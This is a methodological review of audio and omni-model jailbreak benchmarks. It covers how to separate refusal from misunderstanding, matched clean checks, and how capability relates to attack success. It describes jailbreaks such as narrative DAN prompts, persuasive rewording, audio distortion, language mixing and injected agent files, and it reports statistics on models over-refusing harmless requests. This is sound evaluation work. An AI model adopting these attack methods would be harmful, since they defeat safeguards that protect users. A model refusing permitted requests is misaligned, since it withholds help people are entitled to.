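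A second part of the benchmark separates the causes better. In these items the words are harmless and the risk lies in the sound, as when a child asks how to use a power drill. The researchers played each model the request and, separately, asked it whether the speaker was a child or an adult. For Gemini 3 Pro and the thinking version of Qwen3-Omni, they also tried stating in words that the speaker was a child. The table shows how often three models, tested in 2026, identified the child and how often their answers took the child's age into account.

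| Model | Identified the child when asked | Responded appropriately to the voice | Responded appropriately to the written cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni (thinking version) | 92.0% | 18.5% | 58.0% |
| Mimo-Audio | 1.0% | 4.0% | – |

Gemini 3 Pro usually detects from audio that the speaker is a child, and usually responds suitably when told this in writing, but it often fails to use what it detects when answering. The thinking version of Qwen3-Omni has the same problem, and in many cases it also answers unsuitably when given the cue in writing. Mimo-Audio appears not to detect the child at all. When the speaker's anger was stated in words, Gemini 3 Pro responded appropriately only 32.0% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the best text model, so better audio perception alone would not fix its handling of angry speakers.

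The benchmark reports the first two columns separately, so they give only a range for the conditional rate. Gemini 3 Pro responded appropriately in between 27% and 48% of the cases in which it could identify the child. The rate would be 27% if as many of its appropriate responses as possible came in cases where it failed the probe, and 48% if none did. Matching the two results for each clip would give the exact figure.

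Mimo-Audio's 1.0% also shows a weakness of two-way probes. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must have said "adult" almost every time. A model that almost always gave the other answer would score close to 100% on the same clips, even if it ignored the audio. A fair two-way probe therefore needs some clips for which the first answer is right and some for which the second is. *VoxSafeBench* adds such a control to a related task, in which models judged whether a recording's background sound made it unsuitable. The models were right about 46.9% of the unsafe clips and 90.8% of the harmless ones, so they were strongly biased towards calling a clip harmless. An open request for a description, like the probe in Omni-SafetyBench, is much harder to pass by repeating one answer.

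### Harmless twins of harmful requests

A harmless twin is a request that resembles a harmful one in topic and wording but should be answered. For example, the twin of a request for instructions on breaking into a company's network might be a question about how security testers check whether a network is safe. If a model refuses both, its refusal of the harmful request is poor evidence that it recognised the harm. Luo and colleagues likewise recommend that safety tests separate answers to harmful requests from refusals of harmless ones.

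*SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine models on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts. All the requests were spoken, either in one of five European languages or in a mixture of two. A judge model sorted the replies to harmful requests into refusals, harmful answers and "deflections", which neither refuse nor address the request. The table shows refusal rates for requests in a single language, and the last column is the difference between the first two.

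| Model | Refused harmful requests | Refused harmless twins | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 11.6% | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1% | 22.5% | 74.6 |
| Gemma 3n | 95.0% | 39.4% | 55.6 |
| Voxtral | 51.4% | 2.0% | 49.4 |
| SALMONN | 72.0% | 61.8% | 10.2 |

SALMONN refuses harmful requests more often than Voxtral, which makes it look safer, but it refuses harmless requests almost as often, so most of its refusals probably have little to do with harm. Voxtral often complies with harmful requests, but when it refuses, it has evidently understood something about the request. Comparing refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests cannot show why a model refuses a harmless one. The model may have misheard the request, or it may have heard it correctly and refused because of an alarming word.

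Twins can also show whether misunderstanding explains a change in attack success. When the speech mixed two languages other than English, the models' average rate of carrying out harmless twins fell from 70.9% to 55.7%, so they clearly found the speech harder. Misunderstanding alone should have made harmful answers rarer too, but they rose from 16.4% to 20.9%. Ceccatelli and colleagues take this as evidence of a real weakness in refusal. That inference is sound for the average, but SALMONN's harmful answers fell from 24.8% to 10.7% as its handling of the harmless twins got worse.

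The benchmark does not report how often models comply with the harmful requests they understand, but the harmless twins allow a rough estimate. Voxtral's harmful answers rose only from 46.8% in one language to 49.8% in the mixtures, while its success with harmless twins fell from 96.0% to 68.5%. If it understood harmful requests about as often as their twins, it complied with about 48% of those it understood in one language and between 61% and 73% in the mixtures. The range depends on whether the twins it refused count as understood. On this estimate, mixing languages weakened Voxtral's refusals far more than the attack success rate alone indicates.

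Two details of the scoring make it harder to tell refusal from failure to understand. First, Ceccatelli and colleagues count an empty reply as a refusal, but Gemma 3n gave no answer to 91.0% of harmless spoken maths problems, so an empty reply from that model is weak evidence that it noticed any harm. Second, when two people checked the judge's labels, they considered about one in ten of the replies it had labelled refusals to be deflections. The judge almost never confused refusals with harmful answers, but it confused harmful answers with deflections more often. On average, the reviewers saw a deflection in 19% of the replies it had labelled harmful and a harmful answer in 13% of those it had labelled deflections, so the attack success rates are uncertain too.

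### When the attack itself disrupts understanding

A similar problem arises in testing AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with files and tools. An agent may escape an attack simply because it never got far enough in its task to encounter it. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ordinary tasks with attacks planted in the supporting files, checked each run for a specific unsafe action, and reported task success alongside attack success. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 42.6% of its tasks, and 41.8% of the attacks on it succeeded. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6 completed 40.0% of its tasks, but only 15.5% of the attacks on it succeeded. Because the two agents had similar task success, a lack of ability is unlikely to explain the difference in attack success.

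An attack can prevent an agent from completing its task. On a subset of 60 cases, Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 50.0% of the tasks without an attack and 31.7% with one. Counting attacks only in completed tasks would discard the runs in which the attack prevented completion. It is safer to select tasks that the agent can complete without an attack, then count every attack on those tasks.

The same choice arises when an attacker alters a recording. Suppose a model understands 100 original recordings, but the alteration makes 70 of them unintelligible, and the model gives harmful answers to 15 of the other 30. If researchers probe the altered recordings, they count only those 30, and the conditional attack success rate is 50%. This rate measures how the model treats requests it can still follow. Probing the originals keeps all 100 in the count and gives a rate of 15%, which is how often the attack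 succeeds overall.

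## Which clean checks should come first, and how high should the bar be?

Testing whether a model understands each recording roughly doubles the number of queries, so most audio studies instead use a few checks of the model as a whole. Three are worth making before interpreting an attack's results, because each prevents a different false conclusion.

| Check | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
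| The model answers harmless audio correctly | The model resisted the attack (in fact it could not follow the speech) |
| The model refuses plain harmful requests | The attack broke the model's refusals (in fact it would have complied anyway) |
| The altered audio is still intelligible | The model resisted the attack (in fact the alteration destroyed the request) |

The harmless-audio check should come first, because the refusal check is hard to interpret without it. With a 1.2% success rate for plain requests in Russian, SpeechGPT would pass almost any refusal check, but it probably understood very little of the Russian.

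### What a clean score measures

Peng and colleagues ran a harmless-audio check in JALMBench, but they put it in an appendix on defences, mainly to show how much each defence reduces a model's ability. The test has 455 four-option general-knowledge questions, read aloud by a synthetic voice and lasting 18.9 seconds on average. The model also receives a typed instruction to give only its choice. A second model then extracts the chosen letter from the reply, and a reply with no identifiable option gets no credit.

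GPT-4o-Audio got 88.6% right and Gemini 2.0 Flash 87.0%, while SpeechGPT got 3.3% and SALMONN 2.6%, or about 12 of the 455 questions. Picking letters at random would get about 25%, so SALMONN's score can't simply measure how well it hears. If SALMONN was right at least a quarter of the time when it chose an option, it chose one for at most about a tenth of the questions, so most of its replies must have failed on format, regardless of what it had heard.

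SALMONN gave harmful answers to 38.6% of plain spoken requests, the third-highest rate of the 12 models, which confirms that it often understood speech. A study that excluded every model scoring below chance would have dropped SALMONN, one of the easiest models to misuse.

SALMONN is better described as erratic than strict, based on its results in a different test. *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) played 1,495 spoken jailbreak prompts to seven models. Judged by refusal phrases, attacks on SALMONN succeeded only 13.7% of the time, the lowest rate of the seven, and Song and colleagues describe its safety constraints as extremely strict. They also note that it often fails to help with harmless requests. Its replies had the lowest relevance rating of any model, and a separate judge found policy violations in 57.7% of them, compared with 35.0% for GPT-4o. A strict model would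 not produce that combination of results, and neither a multiple-choice score nor a count of refusal phrases is enough on its own to reveal the erratic behavior.

SpeechGPT's 3.3% is misleading in the same way, since PAP, the persuasive rewording attack, succeeded against it for 93.1% of requests. However, Peng and colleagues count a request as successful if any of 40 rewordings works. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 6.5% per attempt would be enough to reach 93.1%. The result shows that SpeechGPT is vulnerable to a persistent attacker, but not that it usually follows what it hears.

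Two additions would make a multiple-choice check more informative. One is to give the model the same questions as text, since a model that also fails the typed version has a problem with format or knowledge and not with hearing. The other is to correct for guessing. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy on four-option questions is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives

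*k* = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

After correcting for guessing, Qwen2-Audio's 44.2% corresponds to knowing about 26% of the answers. LLaMA-Omni's 27.3% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, yet the model gave harmful answers to 58.9% of plain requests. Answering a 19-second question with four options is evidently harder than following a 12-word request.

### Refusal before the attack

The usual refusal check is to play the harmful requests without any attack and report how often the model complies. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports this rate for nine models before the audio was edited. On openly harmful requests, compliance ranged from 0.7% for GPT-4o-Audio to 47.5% for BLSP, an early open model.

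These starting rates affect how to interpret the attack results. BLSP gave harmful answers to 49.0% of requests after one change in volume, and the smaller version of SALMONN did so for 51.7% after machine noise was added. Although these final rates are similar, the volume change added only 1.5 points for BLSP, while the noise added 20.3 points for SALMONN, which started at 31.4%.

The check is fair only if plain requests get as many attempts as the attack. In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues made 32 edited versions of each of 262 requests and counted a request as a success if any version worked. VITA-1.5's success rate rose from 3.4% to 47.7%, but the 3.4% came from a single attempt per request. If attempts were independent, 32 repeats of the unedited recording would have reached about 67%. Attempts are far from independent, because a model tends to refuse the same requests each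 time, so the edits probably did contribute. Playing each unedited recording 32 times would show how much the edits added.

The scoring method also affects whether a model passes. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen and colleagues chose omni-models from developers whose models do well on clean benchmarks, including VoiceBench, then confirmed that the chosen models refuse plain requests. The five models' mean StrongREJECT scores on plain spoken requests ranged from 0.04 to 0.09, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that later differences come from the attacks. But the share of the same replies that contained no refusal phrase ranged from 0.20 to 0.38. With a limit of 0.10, all five models would pass on the first measure and fail on the second.

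Another approach is to select only test items that the unattacked model passes. Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *I am bad*, kept 140 harmful prompts that SALMONN-7B declined and 20 science questions that it answered correctly. The prompts and questions were text, and the attack was a recording played alongside them. Because the model had declined every harmful prompt, harmful answers under attack can't simply reflect requests it would have granted anyway. However, the resulting success rate applies only to requests that the model already refuses, and the 20 questions test whether the recording damages the model's reasoning, not whether the model can hear. Each question is also worth five percentage points, so small losses would be hard to detect.

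Gupta and colleagues also found that unoptimised random noise led to harmful answers 8% of the time. Their strongest attack reached 65% on the type of content it targeted, so noise alone doesn't account for most of its effect, but the baseline for this kind of attack should be an irrelevant recording rather than silence.

### Intelligibility after the alteration

Song and colleagues made the most explicit attempt to check that altered speech is still intelligible. They added distortion in up to 15 rounds, took ten clips from each round, and had three people rate the 150 clips from 0 (completely masked) to 10 (completely clear). After 13 rounds, most clips scored below 4, a level at which listeners lose much of the speech. The researchers then applied 13 rounds to the whole dataset, transcribed the original and distorted versions with Whisper, and measured how similar the transcripts were.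 They used the average similarity, 0.638, as their threshold.

The threshold is lenient because it comes from the level of distortion at which most clips were hard to understand. It is also an average, so many clips at that level would fall below it. Song and colleagues were more careful when they built the attack set, stopping at ten rounds and checking every altered clip by hand. But a clip that people and Whisper can follow may still be too hard for the model under test. Their results for five models from 2025 or earlier suggest that this sometimes happened.

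| Model | Replies without a refusal phrase, original audio | Same, altered audio | Relevance (1 to 5), original audio | Same, altered audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 35.6% | 43.3% | 1.78 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 49.1% | 52.6% | 3.14 | 2.73 |
| DiVA | 58.0% | 67.4% | 2.74 | 2.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.1% | 73.7% | 3.27 | 2.88 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 31.4% | 2.80 | 2.63 |

All five models refused less often when the audio was altered, but their replies also became less relevant to the request. Greater willingness to help alone should have made the replies more relevant, so some of the extra "successes" were probably replies to a misheard request. Confusion explains only part of the effect, since the average harm rating for Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 3.08 to 3.43 out of 5. For the other four models, the rating changed by little more than 0.1 in either direction.

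Jailbreak-AudioBench has no comparable safeguard. Cheng and colleagues say their intonation edits preserve intelligibility, but they publish no measurement of it with their results. One of these edits cut the smaller SALMONN's rate of harmful answers from 31.4% to 3.8%, and faster speech cut the larger version's from 31.3% to 8.4%. Without an intelligibility check, these drops could be mistaken for improved safety when the models may have failed to understand the requests. The noise level is also unclear. The paper gives a signal-to-noise ratio of −30 decibels, which taken literally means noise a thousand times as powerful as the speech. The larger SALMONN still gave harmful answers to 58.9% of requests with crowd noise, so the noise was probably 30 decibels quieter than the speech.

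### Excluding weak models or reporting both scores

A study can require a minimum clean score for entry, or it can test every model and report the clean score beside the attack score. The case for an entry requirement is partly practical. Jailbreak-AudioBench took about 9,200 hours of GPU time and tested GPT-4o-Audio on only about a tenth of the requests because of the cost. A short harmless test could save much of the time and money spent on models for which a failed attack would be little evidence of robustness. It would also keep models that barely understand speech from topping a safety ranking.

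The results depend on how high the bar is. The table below gives JALMBench's average success rates, recalculated using only the models that reach a given minimum accuracy on the 455 questions. DAN is the narrative jailbreak.

| Minimum accuracy | Models left | Plain requests | DAN, spoken | PAP, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 21.5% | 22.8% | 90.4% |
| 25% | 9 | 19.1% | 28.0% | 90.1% |
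| 50% | 4 | 10.8% | 42.1% | 87.2% |

DAN seems to add almost nothing to the success rate of a plain request when there is no minimum, but nearly quadruples it with a minimum of 50%. PAP's average hardly changes. The DAN result at 50% also depends on GLM-4-Voice, which passes with 52.5% and a margin of error of about 4.6 points. If a rerun put that model just below 50%, the DAN average would drop from 42.1% to 35.2%.

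Reporting both scores avoids these problems and keeps the successful attacks on weak models, which are real evidence of harm. It should be the default. A bar is still useful for deciding which claims the results can support, and its height should depend on the claim. Suppose a study finds that attacks succeed 15% of the time on one model and 30% on another, and wants to call the first model safer. In the worst case, the first model would have answered harmfully every request that it failed to understand. The claim survives that case only if the share it missed is smaller than the 15-point gap, so it must have understood more than 85%. In general,

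minimum understanding = 1 − (higher attack success rate − lower attack success rate)

The requirement applies to the model that looks safer, since better understanding could only add to the other model's harmful answers. If their attack success rates differed by 5 points, the safer-looking model would need to have understood 95% of the recordings. Spoken DAN attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time against SpeechGPT and 5.7% against GPT-4o-Audio, so calling SpeechGPT more robust would require evidence that it understood over 95% of those recordings. The rule is strict, because a model would probably have refused some of the requests it missed even if it had understood them, but it avoids guessing how many.

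### Matching the check to the attack

In that formula, understanding must mean how well the model understands the attack recordings, and a general benchmark is a poor substitute for measuring this. The leading models of 2026 score nearly the same on VoiceBench, and results on its short clips are weak evidence of how well a model understands a five-minute jailbreak or a request in Korean. A useful check has the same language, length, voice and task format as the attack.

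Language and length can each change the result greatly. Peng and colleagues tested harmless questions only in English, but plain harmful requests in ten languages. Their longest attack recordings average about 17 times the length of the harmless questions. A layered-story jailbreak succeeded against SALMONN 68.3% of the time as text and 1.6% as speech, and no score on short questions would have predicted that drop.

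A speaker's accent can affect individual models even when the average across models doesn't change. Switching the synthetic speaker from an American to a British accent left the 12-model average rate for plain harmful requests at 22.1%, but SALMONN's rate fell from 38.6% to 19.1% and Spirit LM's rose from 27.2% to 39.8%. Testing SALMONN on harmless requests in an American accent would not show whether the British accent had made it more cautious or less able to understand the speech.

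SALMONN's multiple-choice score has already shown the danger of testing a model in one task format and attacking it in another. *The Alignment Curse* includes a subtler case, ReNeLLM, a text jailbreak that relies on layout and punctuation, which a synthetic voice may skip or read out as words. ReNeLLM's mean StrongREJECT score fell from 0.71 as text to 0.45 as speech, on models chosen partly for their strong clean results. The request can lose meaning in the conversion from text to speech, before anyone alters the audio, so the intelligibility check should cover that conversion too.

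The simplest matched check is to apply the same attack to a harmless request. If a jailbreak hides a harmful request in a long story, researchers can hide a harmless one in the same story, with the same voice and edits, and see whether the model carries it out. As with comprehension probes, they should count refusals separately.

Much of the material for such a check already exists. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o write a harmless counterpart to each of their 246 harmful requests, then converted the counterparts to speech. A request for a bomb-making tutorial, for example, became one for a papier-mâché volcano. They used these counterparts only to plot how models represent different requests internally. Scoring the models' replies to them, with and without the jailbreak wording, would have provided a matched check for all four text jailbreaks in the benchmark.

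The method doesn't suit every attack. An optimised perturbation is often tailored to one recording and can't be reused with a different request, so researchers have to probe the altered recording itself.

### A worked protocol

Suppose researchers want to compare two invented models, E and F, on a jailbreak that hides a request in a one-minute spoken story with background noise. They have 200 harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts, and the attack gets one attempt per request. They could proceed as follows:

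1. Give each model the 100 harmless requests as text and as plain speech.
2. Play the 200 harmful requests as plain speech, with one attempt each to match the attack.
3. Put the 100 harmless requests into the story, with the same voice and noise. Ask two people to write down the request they hear in each recording, then play the recordings to the models.
4. Run the attack with the 200 harmful requests.

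Say the listeners identify 98 of the 100 hidden requests, so the recordings are intelligible, and the models produce these results:

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests carried out, typed | 99 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Harmless requests carried out, plain speech | 97 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Harmful answers to plain requests | 4% | 6% |
| Harmless requests carried out, inside the story | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
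| Attack success rate | 35% | 20% |

Both models would pass an ordinary clean check and an ordinary refusal check, and F would then look clearly safer. The matched check undermines that conclusion. Because the attack success rates differ by 15 points, F would need to understand more than 85% of the recordings for it to hold, but F carried out only 60 of the 100 harmless requests.

Those counts are themselves uncertain. For a share *p* measured on *n* items, the usual 95% confidence interval is approximately

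*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For F, this gives 60% ± 9.6 points, or about 50% to 70%, well short of 85%. If F had understood every request, and had complied with the ones it missed as often as with the others, its attack success rate would be about 33% (20 divided by 0.60). The same calculation gives 39% for E. The uncertainty in F's matched check alone means its rate could be anywhere from 29% to 40%, so the results don't support ranking the two models. They do show that the story raised harmful answers from 4% to 35% for E and from 6% to 20% for F, since both increases are much larger than sampling error would explain.

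If F had carried out 90 of the 100 hidden requests, its interval would have been 84% to 96%. (The Wilson interval, which is more accurate near 0% and 100%, gives 83% to 94%.) The score of 90% is above the bar, but the lower end of the interval is just below it, so 100 items would not be quite enough to show that F clears the bar. With 400 items and the same score, the interval would narrow to 87% to 93%, and F would clear the bar.

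## Are more capable models attacked successfully more often or less often?

It depends on the attack. Audio-language models that do well on ordinary audio tend to comply with plain harmful requests less often than weaker models do. Jailbreaks show no consistent pattern, and at least one that requires following a long spoken passage succeeds far more often against strong models. These findings come from small groups of models that differ in much more than capability, so they are better evidence of which models are safer than of why those models are safer.

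The usual way to measure such a pattern is the correlation coefficient, *r*. For a set of models with clean scores *x* and attack success rates *y*,

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²)

where *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages. It runs from −1 to +1. A negative value means that attacks succeed less often against more capable models, and a value near zero means that the two scores have no straight-line relationship.

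### Twelve models in JALMBench

In JALMBench, Peng and colleagues measured accuracy on harmless spoken questions and attack success rate for the same 12 models. The table below groups the models by that accuracy and gives each group's average attack success rate for plain requests, the narrative jailbreak DAN and the persuasive rewording PAP.

| Clean accuracy | Models | Plain requests | DAN, spoken | PAP, spoken |
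|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | SALMONN, SpeechGPT, Spirit LM | 29% | 7% | 91% |
| 25% to 50% | DiVA, Freeze-Omni, LLaMA-Omni, Qwen2-Audio, VITA-1.0 | 26% | 17% | 92% |
| Above 50% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GLM-4-Voice, GPT-4o-Audio, VITA-1.5 | 11% | 42% | 87% |

The strongest models comply with plain requests less than half as often as the weakest, but DAN works on them about six times as often. A researcher who tested only one of the two would reach a confident but misleading conclusion about how capability relates to safety.

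Attack success also varies widely between models in the same group, which the averages don't show. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-Audio have almost the same clean accuracy, yet DAN succeeds 72.4% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 5.7% against GPT-4o-Audio. A model probably has to understand DAN's narrative for the attack to work, but it can understand the narrative without complying.

The next table gives three correlations with clean accuracy across all 12 models, calculated from the published results. Peng and colleagues do not report these correlations. The SSJ attack requires the model to combine speech with text.

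| Attack success rate | Correlation with clean accuracy | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | −0.56 or −0.58 | −0.87 to +0.02 |
| SSJ | +0.31 | −0.32 to +0.75 |
| Average over attacks | −0.13 | −0.65 to +0.48 |

The intervals are very wide. With *n* models, a correlation passes the conventional 5% significance test only if its size exceeds

*t* / √(*t*² + *n* − 2)

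where *t* is the critical value of Student's t distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom. For 12 models *t* is 2.23, so the bar is about 0.58. The results for SSJ and for the average over attacks are nowhere near it.

Whether the correlation for plain requests is statistically significant depends on a discrepancy in the paper. Peng and colleagues give two success rates for GLM-4-Voice, 19.5% and 26.4%. The correlation is about −0.58 with the lower rate, which is just significant, and about −0.56 with the higher rate, which just misses significance. A finding that depends on a seven-point difference in one model's score is suggestive at best. Each attack also has its own correlation, and the more of them a researcher tests, the more likely it is that one will be significant by chance.

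The choice of models also affects the result. Three models have clean scores below 25%, which are of little use for judging how well they understand audio. Without them, the correlation for plain requests is roughly −0.5. That is not much weaker, but with only nine models, the magnitude needed for statistical significance rises to 0.67.

Most of the remaining gap comes from LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0, the two models with too little safety training for audio. Plain requests succeed about 9% of the time on average against the other three models in the middle group, compared with 11% against the strongest group. So among models with reasonable safety training for speech, JALMBench shows no sign that those with higher clean accuracy give fewer harmful answers to plain requests.

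PAP doesn't settle the question either, because it gets 40 attempts at each request and almost always succeeds. Suppose one model complies with 7% of individual attempts and another with 30%. If attempts were independent, the first would comply at least once on 94.5% of requests after 40 tries, and the second on practically all of them. A fourfold difference in compliance per attempt would shrink to five or six percentage points, about the same as the gap between the groups in the table. AdvWave's average success rate is 96.2%, which leaves even less room for differences between models. Attacks this successful show that all the models are vulnerable, but not which are more vulnerable, and including these attacks in an average pulls the correlation towards zero. Success per attempt, or the number of attempts before the first success, would distinguish the models better.

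Testing more models would help most. A study needs about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 if the true correlation is 0.3.

### Refusal of plain requests by 40 voice systems

VoiceBench has a larger sample, but it covers only plain requests. In 2026 its public leaderboard listed 40 systems, each with a refusal rate on 520 harmful instructions and eight capability scores. In the table below, capability is the average of the eight capability scores, with 1-to-5 ratings converted to percentages.

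| Systems, by capability | Average capability | Average refusal rate | Range of refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten | 83.4 | 98.1% | 91.2% to 100% |
| 11th to 20th | 67.9 | 98.1% | 94.8% to 100% |
| 21st to 30th | 53.4 | 89.7% | 59.6% to 100% |
| Bottom ten | 36.3 | 59.1% | 11.4% to 94.8% |

More capable systems tend to refuse more harmful requests. The correlation between capability and refusal is +0.60, well above the threshold of 0.31 for 40 systems. Using the leaderboard's overall score would have inflated the correlation to 0.69, because that score includes refusal.

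The VoiceBench result points in the same direction as JALMBench's results on plain requests, but VoiceBench's scoring method may exaggerate it. VoiceBench searches for refusal phrases, so an irrelevant reply to a misheard request lowers a system's refusal rate and makes the system look less safe. JALMBench's judge would record the same reply as harmless, which makes the system look safer.

It is hard to say how much of the correlation this explains. LLaMA-Omni has the lowest refusal rate, at 11.4%, and its JALMBench results confirm that it gives harmful answers. Mini-Omni refuses 37.1% of the harmful instructions but scores only 13.9% on VoiceBench's factual questions, so many of its replies to the rest may be useless. SLAM-Omni refuses 94.2% of the harmful instructions, although it scores only 4.2% on the factual questions and about chance on the general-knowledge ones. Either it recognises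 harm much better than it understands anything else, or it gives stock refusals to a certain kind of speech.

Some of the 40 systems are closely related, so they are not independent cases and the test understates the uncertainty. Seven belong to the Ultravox family, and five are pipelines that join a speech recogniser to a text model. Several of the pipelines share a recogniser or use language models from the same family. Related systems tend to have similar scores for reasons unrelated to any general link between capability and safety.

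Refusal rates barely distinguish the systems in the stronger half of the list. Eighteen of the top 20 refuse at least 97% of the 520 instructions, and one percentage point is only about five instructions. The correlation within this half is +0.20, far below the 0.44 needed for statistical significance. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, which leads the leaderboard, refuses all 520.

Models that refuse nearly all harmful instructions on one benchmark can still give many harmful answers on another. VITA-1.5, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 and MiniCPM-o all refused between 97% and 98% of VoiceBench's harmful instructions. On the audio-visual part of Omni-SafetyBench, they gave harmful answers to 37%, 46% and 60%, respectively, of the requests they understood. Of the three, VITA-1.5 had the lowest rate of harmful answers on Omni-SafetyBench and the lowest capability score on VoiceBench.

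### Successive models from the same developer

Omni-SafetyBench counts only requests that a model understood, and it contains no jailbreaks. The table shows the conditional attack success rates that Pan and colleagues measured for 11 omni-models and their average Safety-scores, where higher is safer.

| Model | One medium | Two media | Audio-visual | Average Safety-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 0.78 |
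| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% | 20.5% | 28.8% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% | 0.67 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9% | 25.6% | 36.8% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 18.4% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 26.9% | 33.5% | 37.9% | 0.53 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.7% | 36.5% | 46.3% | 0.52 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% | 0.43 |
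| Unified-IO 2 | 60.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% | 0.30 |

Alibaba's Qwen models get safer from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to the 7B version to Qwen3-Omni. The Safety-score rises from 0.53 to 0.56 to 0.67, and the rate of harmful answers falls in all three columns. Google's smaller Flash model also improves from version 2.5 to version 3.

On audio-visual inputs, the share of understood requests that Gemini Pro answered harmfully rose from 11.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 27.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Sampling error can't explain a gap of 16 points, since each figure covers 12 versions of up to 972 requests. The two models are almost level on inputs in a single medium, so the problem affects combinations of media. The average Safety-score is 0.78 for both models and does not reflect the increase, perhaps partly because Gemini 3 Pro's published audio-visual score is too high to be consistent with its rates.

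Pan and colleagues did not publish a clean-input capability score for each model, so their results do not allow a proper correlation between capability and attack success. Treating a newer or larger model as more capable is an assumption, though a safe one for Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni and probably for Gemini.

The same limit applies to the ten open models that Feng and colleagues tested in May 2026, this time with real jailbreaks. The ten include a smaller and a larger model from each of two developers. The last column averages results across plain requests and five attacks.

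| Model | Refused harmless requests | Plain harmful requests | Spoken narrative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Audio 4B | 56% | 1% | 9% | 5.3% |
| MOSS-Audio 8B | 12% | 7% | 35% | 27.0% |
| Voxtral Mini, 3B | 10% | 6% | 75% | 41.5% |
| Voxtral Small, 24B | 1% | 19% | 86% | 54.0% |

In both families, attacks succeed more often against the larger model, and so do plain harmful requests. This is the reverse of the pattern in VoiceBench. The larger models also refuse far fewer harmless requests. MOSS-Audio 4B refused more than half of them, and a model that refuses so often will resist many attacks even if it can't recognise harm.

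Across all ten models, those that are generally less helpful tend to be attacked successfully less often. The correlation between the share of harmless requests refused and the average attack success rate, calculated from the published results, is −0.75. With ten models, a correlation stronger than about ±0.63 is statistically significant at the 5% level. MOSS-Audio 4B is an extreme case, but leaving it out strengthens the correlation to −0.80.

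That number could mean that some models are more cautious than others with every kind of request, or that some understand less. Feng and colleagues' judge counted a harmless request as refused if the reply cited a lack of ability or redirected the user without helping, and a model that misheard the request could easily reply in either way. Without a clean score for each model, the data can't show how much each explanation contributes.

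Model size alone predicts little about how often attacks succeed. By far the largest models in the test, Qwen3-Omni (30 billion parameters) and Voxtral Small (24 billion), have average attack success rates of 13.7% and 54.0%, respectively.

### A general capability score

The correlations so far each use whatever clean test was available. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) developed a more systematic method for text models, to test whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety were measuring capability instead. If they were, a developer could train a bigger model and advertise its higher "safety" score as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing".

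The method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on many capability benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and 26 chat models.
2. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across the models. Each model's weighted sum is its capability score. In the chat models this single number captured 70.8% of the variation across benchmarks.
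3. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on a safety benchmark, after flipping any scale on which higher means less safe. For attacks, that means using the share that failed.

A Spearman correlation compares the order of the models instead of their exact scores, so one extreme model has less influence. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. In their study, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, which gives a sense of what counts as high. Two tests of how well models satisfy human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, correlated with capability at 0.787 and 0.621, so by that standard these tests measured much the same thing as the capability benchmarks.

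VoiceBench's refusal rate also correlates with average capability, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.75 across the 40 systems. (This uses a plain average in place of the principal component.) That is about as strong as the usual correlation between two capability tests. Within the top 20 systems, the correlation drops to 0.44, just above the cutoff for a low correlation, and depends on differences of a few requests.

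A high correlation does not prove that capability causes safety, because developers who can afford to train a strong model can usually also afford to train it to refuse harmful requests. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability.

Later studies of text models found weaker relationships when they looked at harmful behaviour rather than general helpfulness. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents tend towards dangerous actions. It reports a correlation of about +0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro has one of the highest ratings and one of the worst safety results, while Claude 4 Sonnet is also highly rated but considerably safer.

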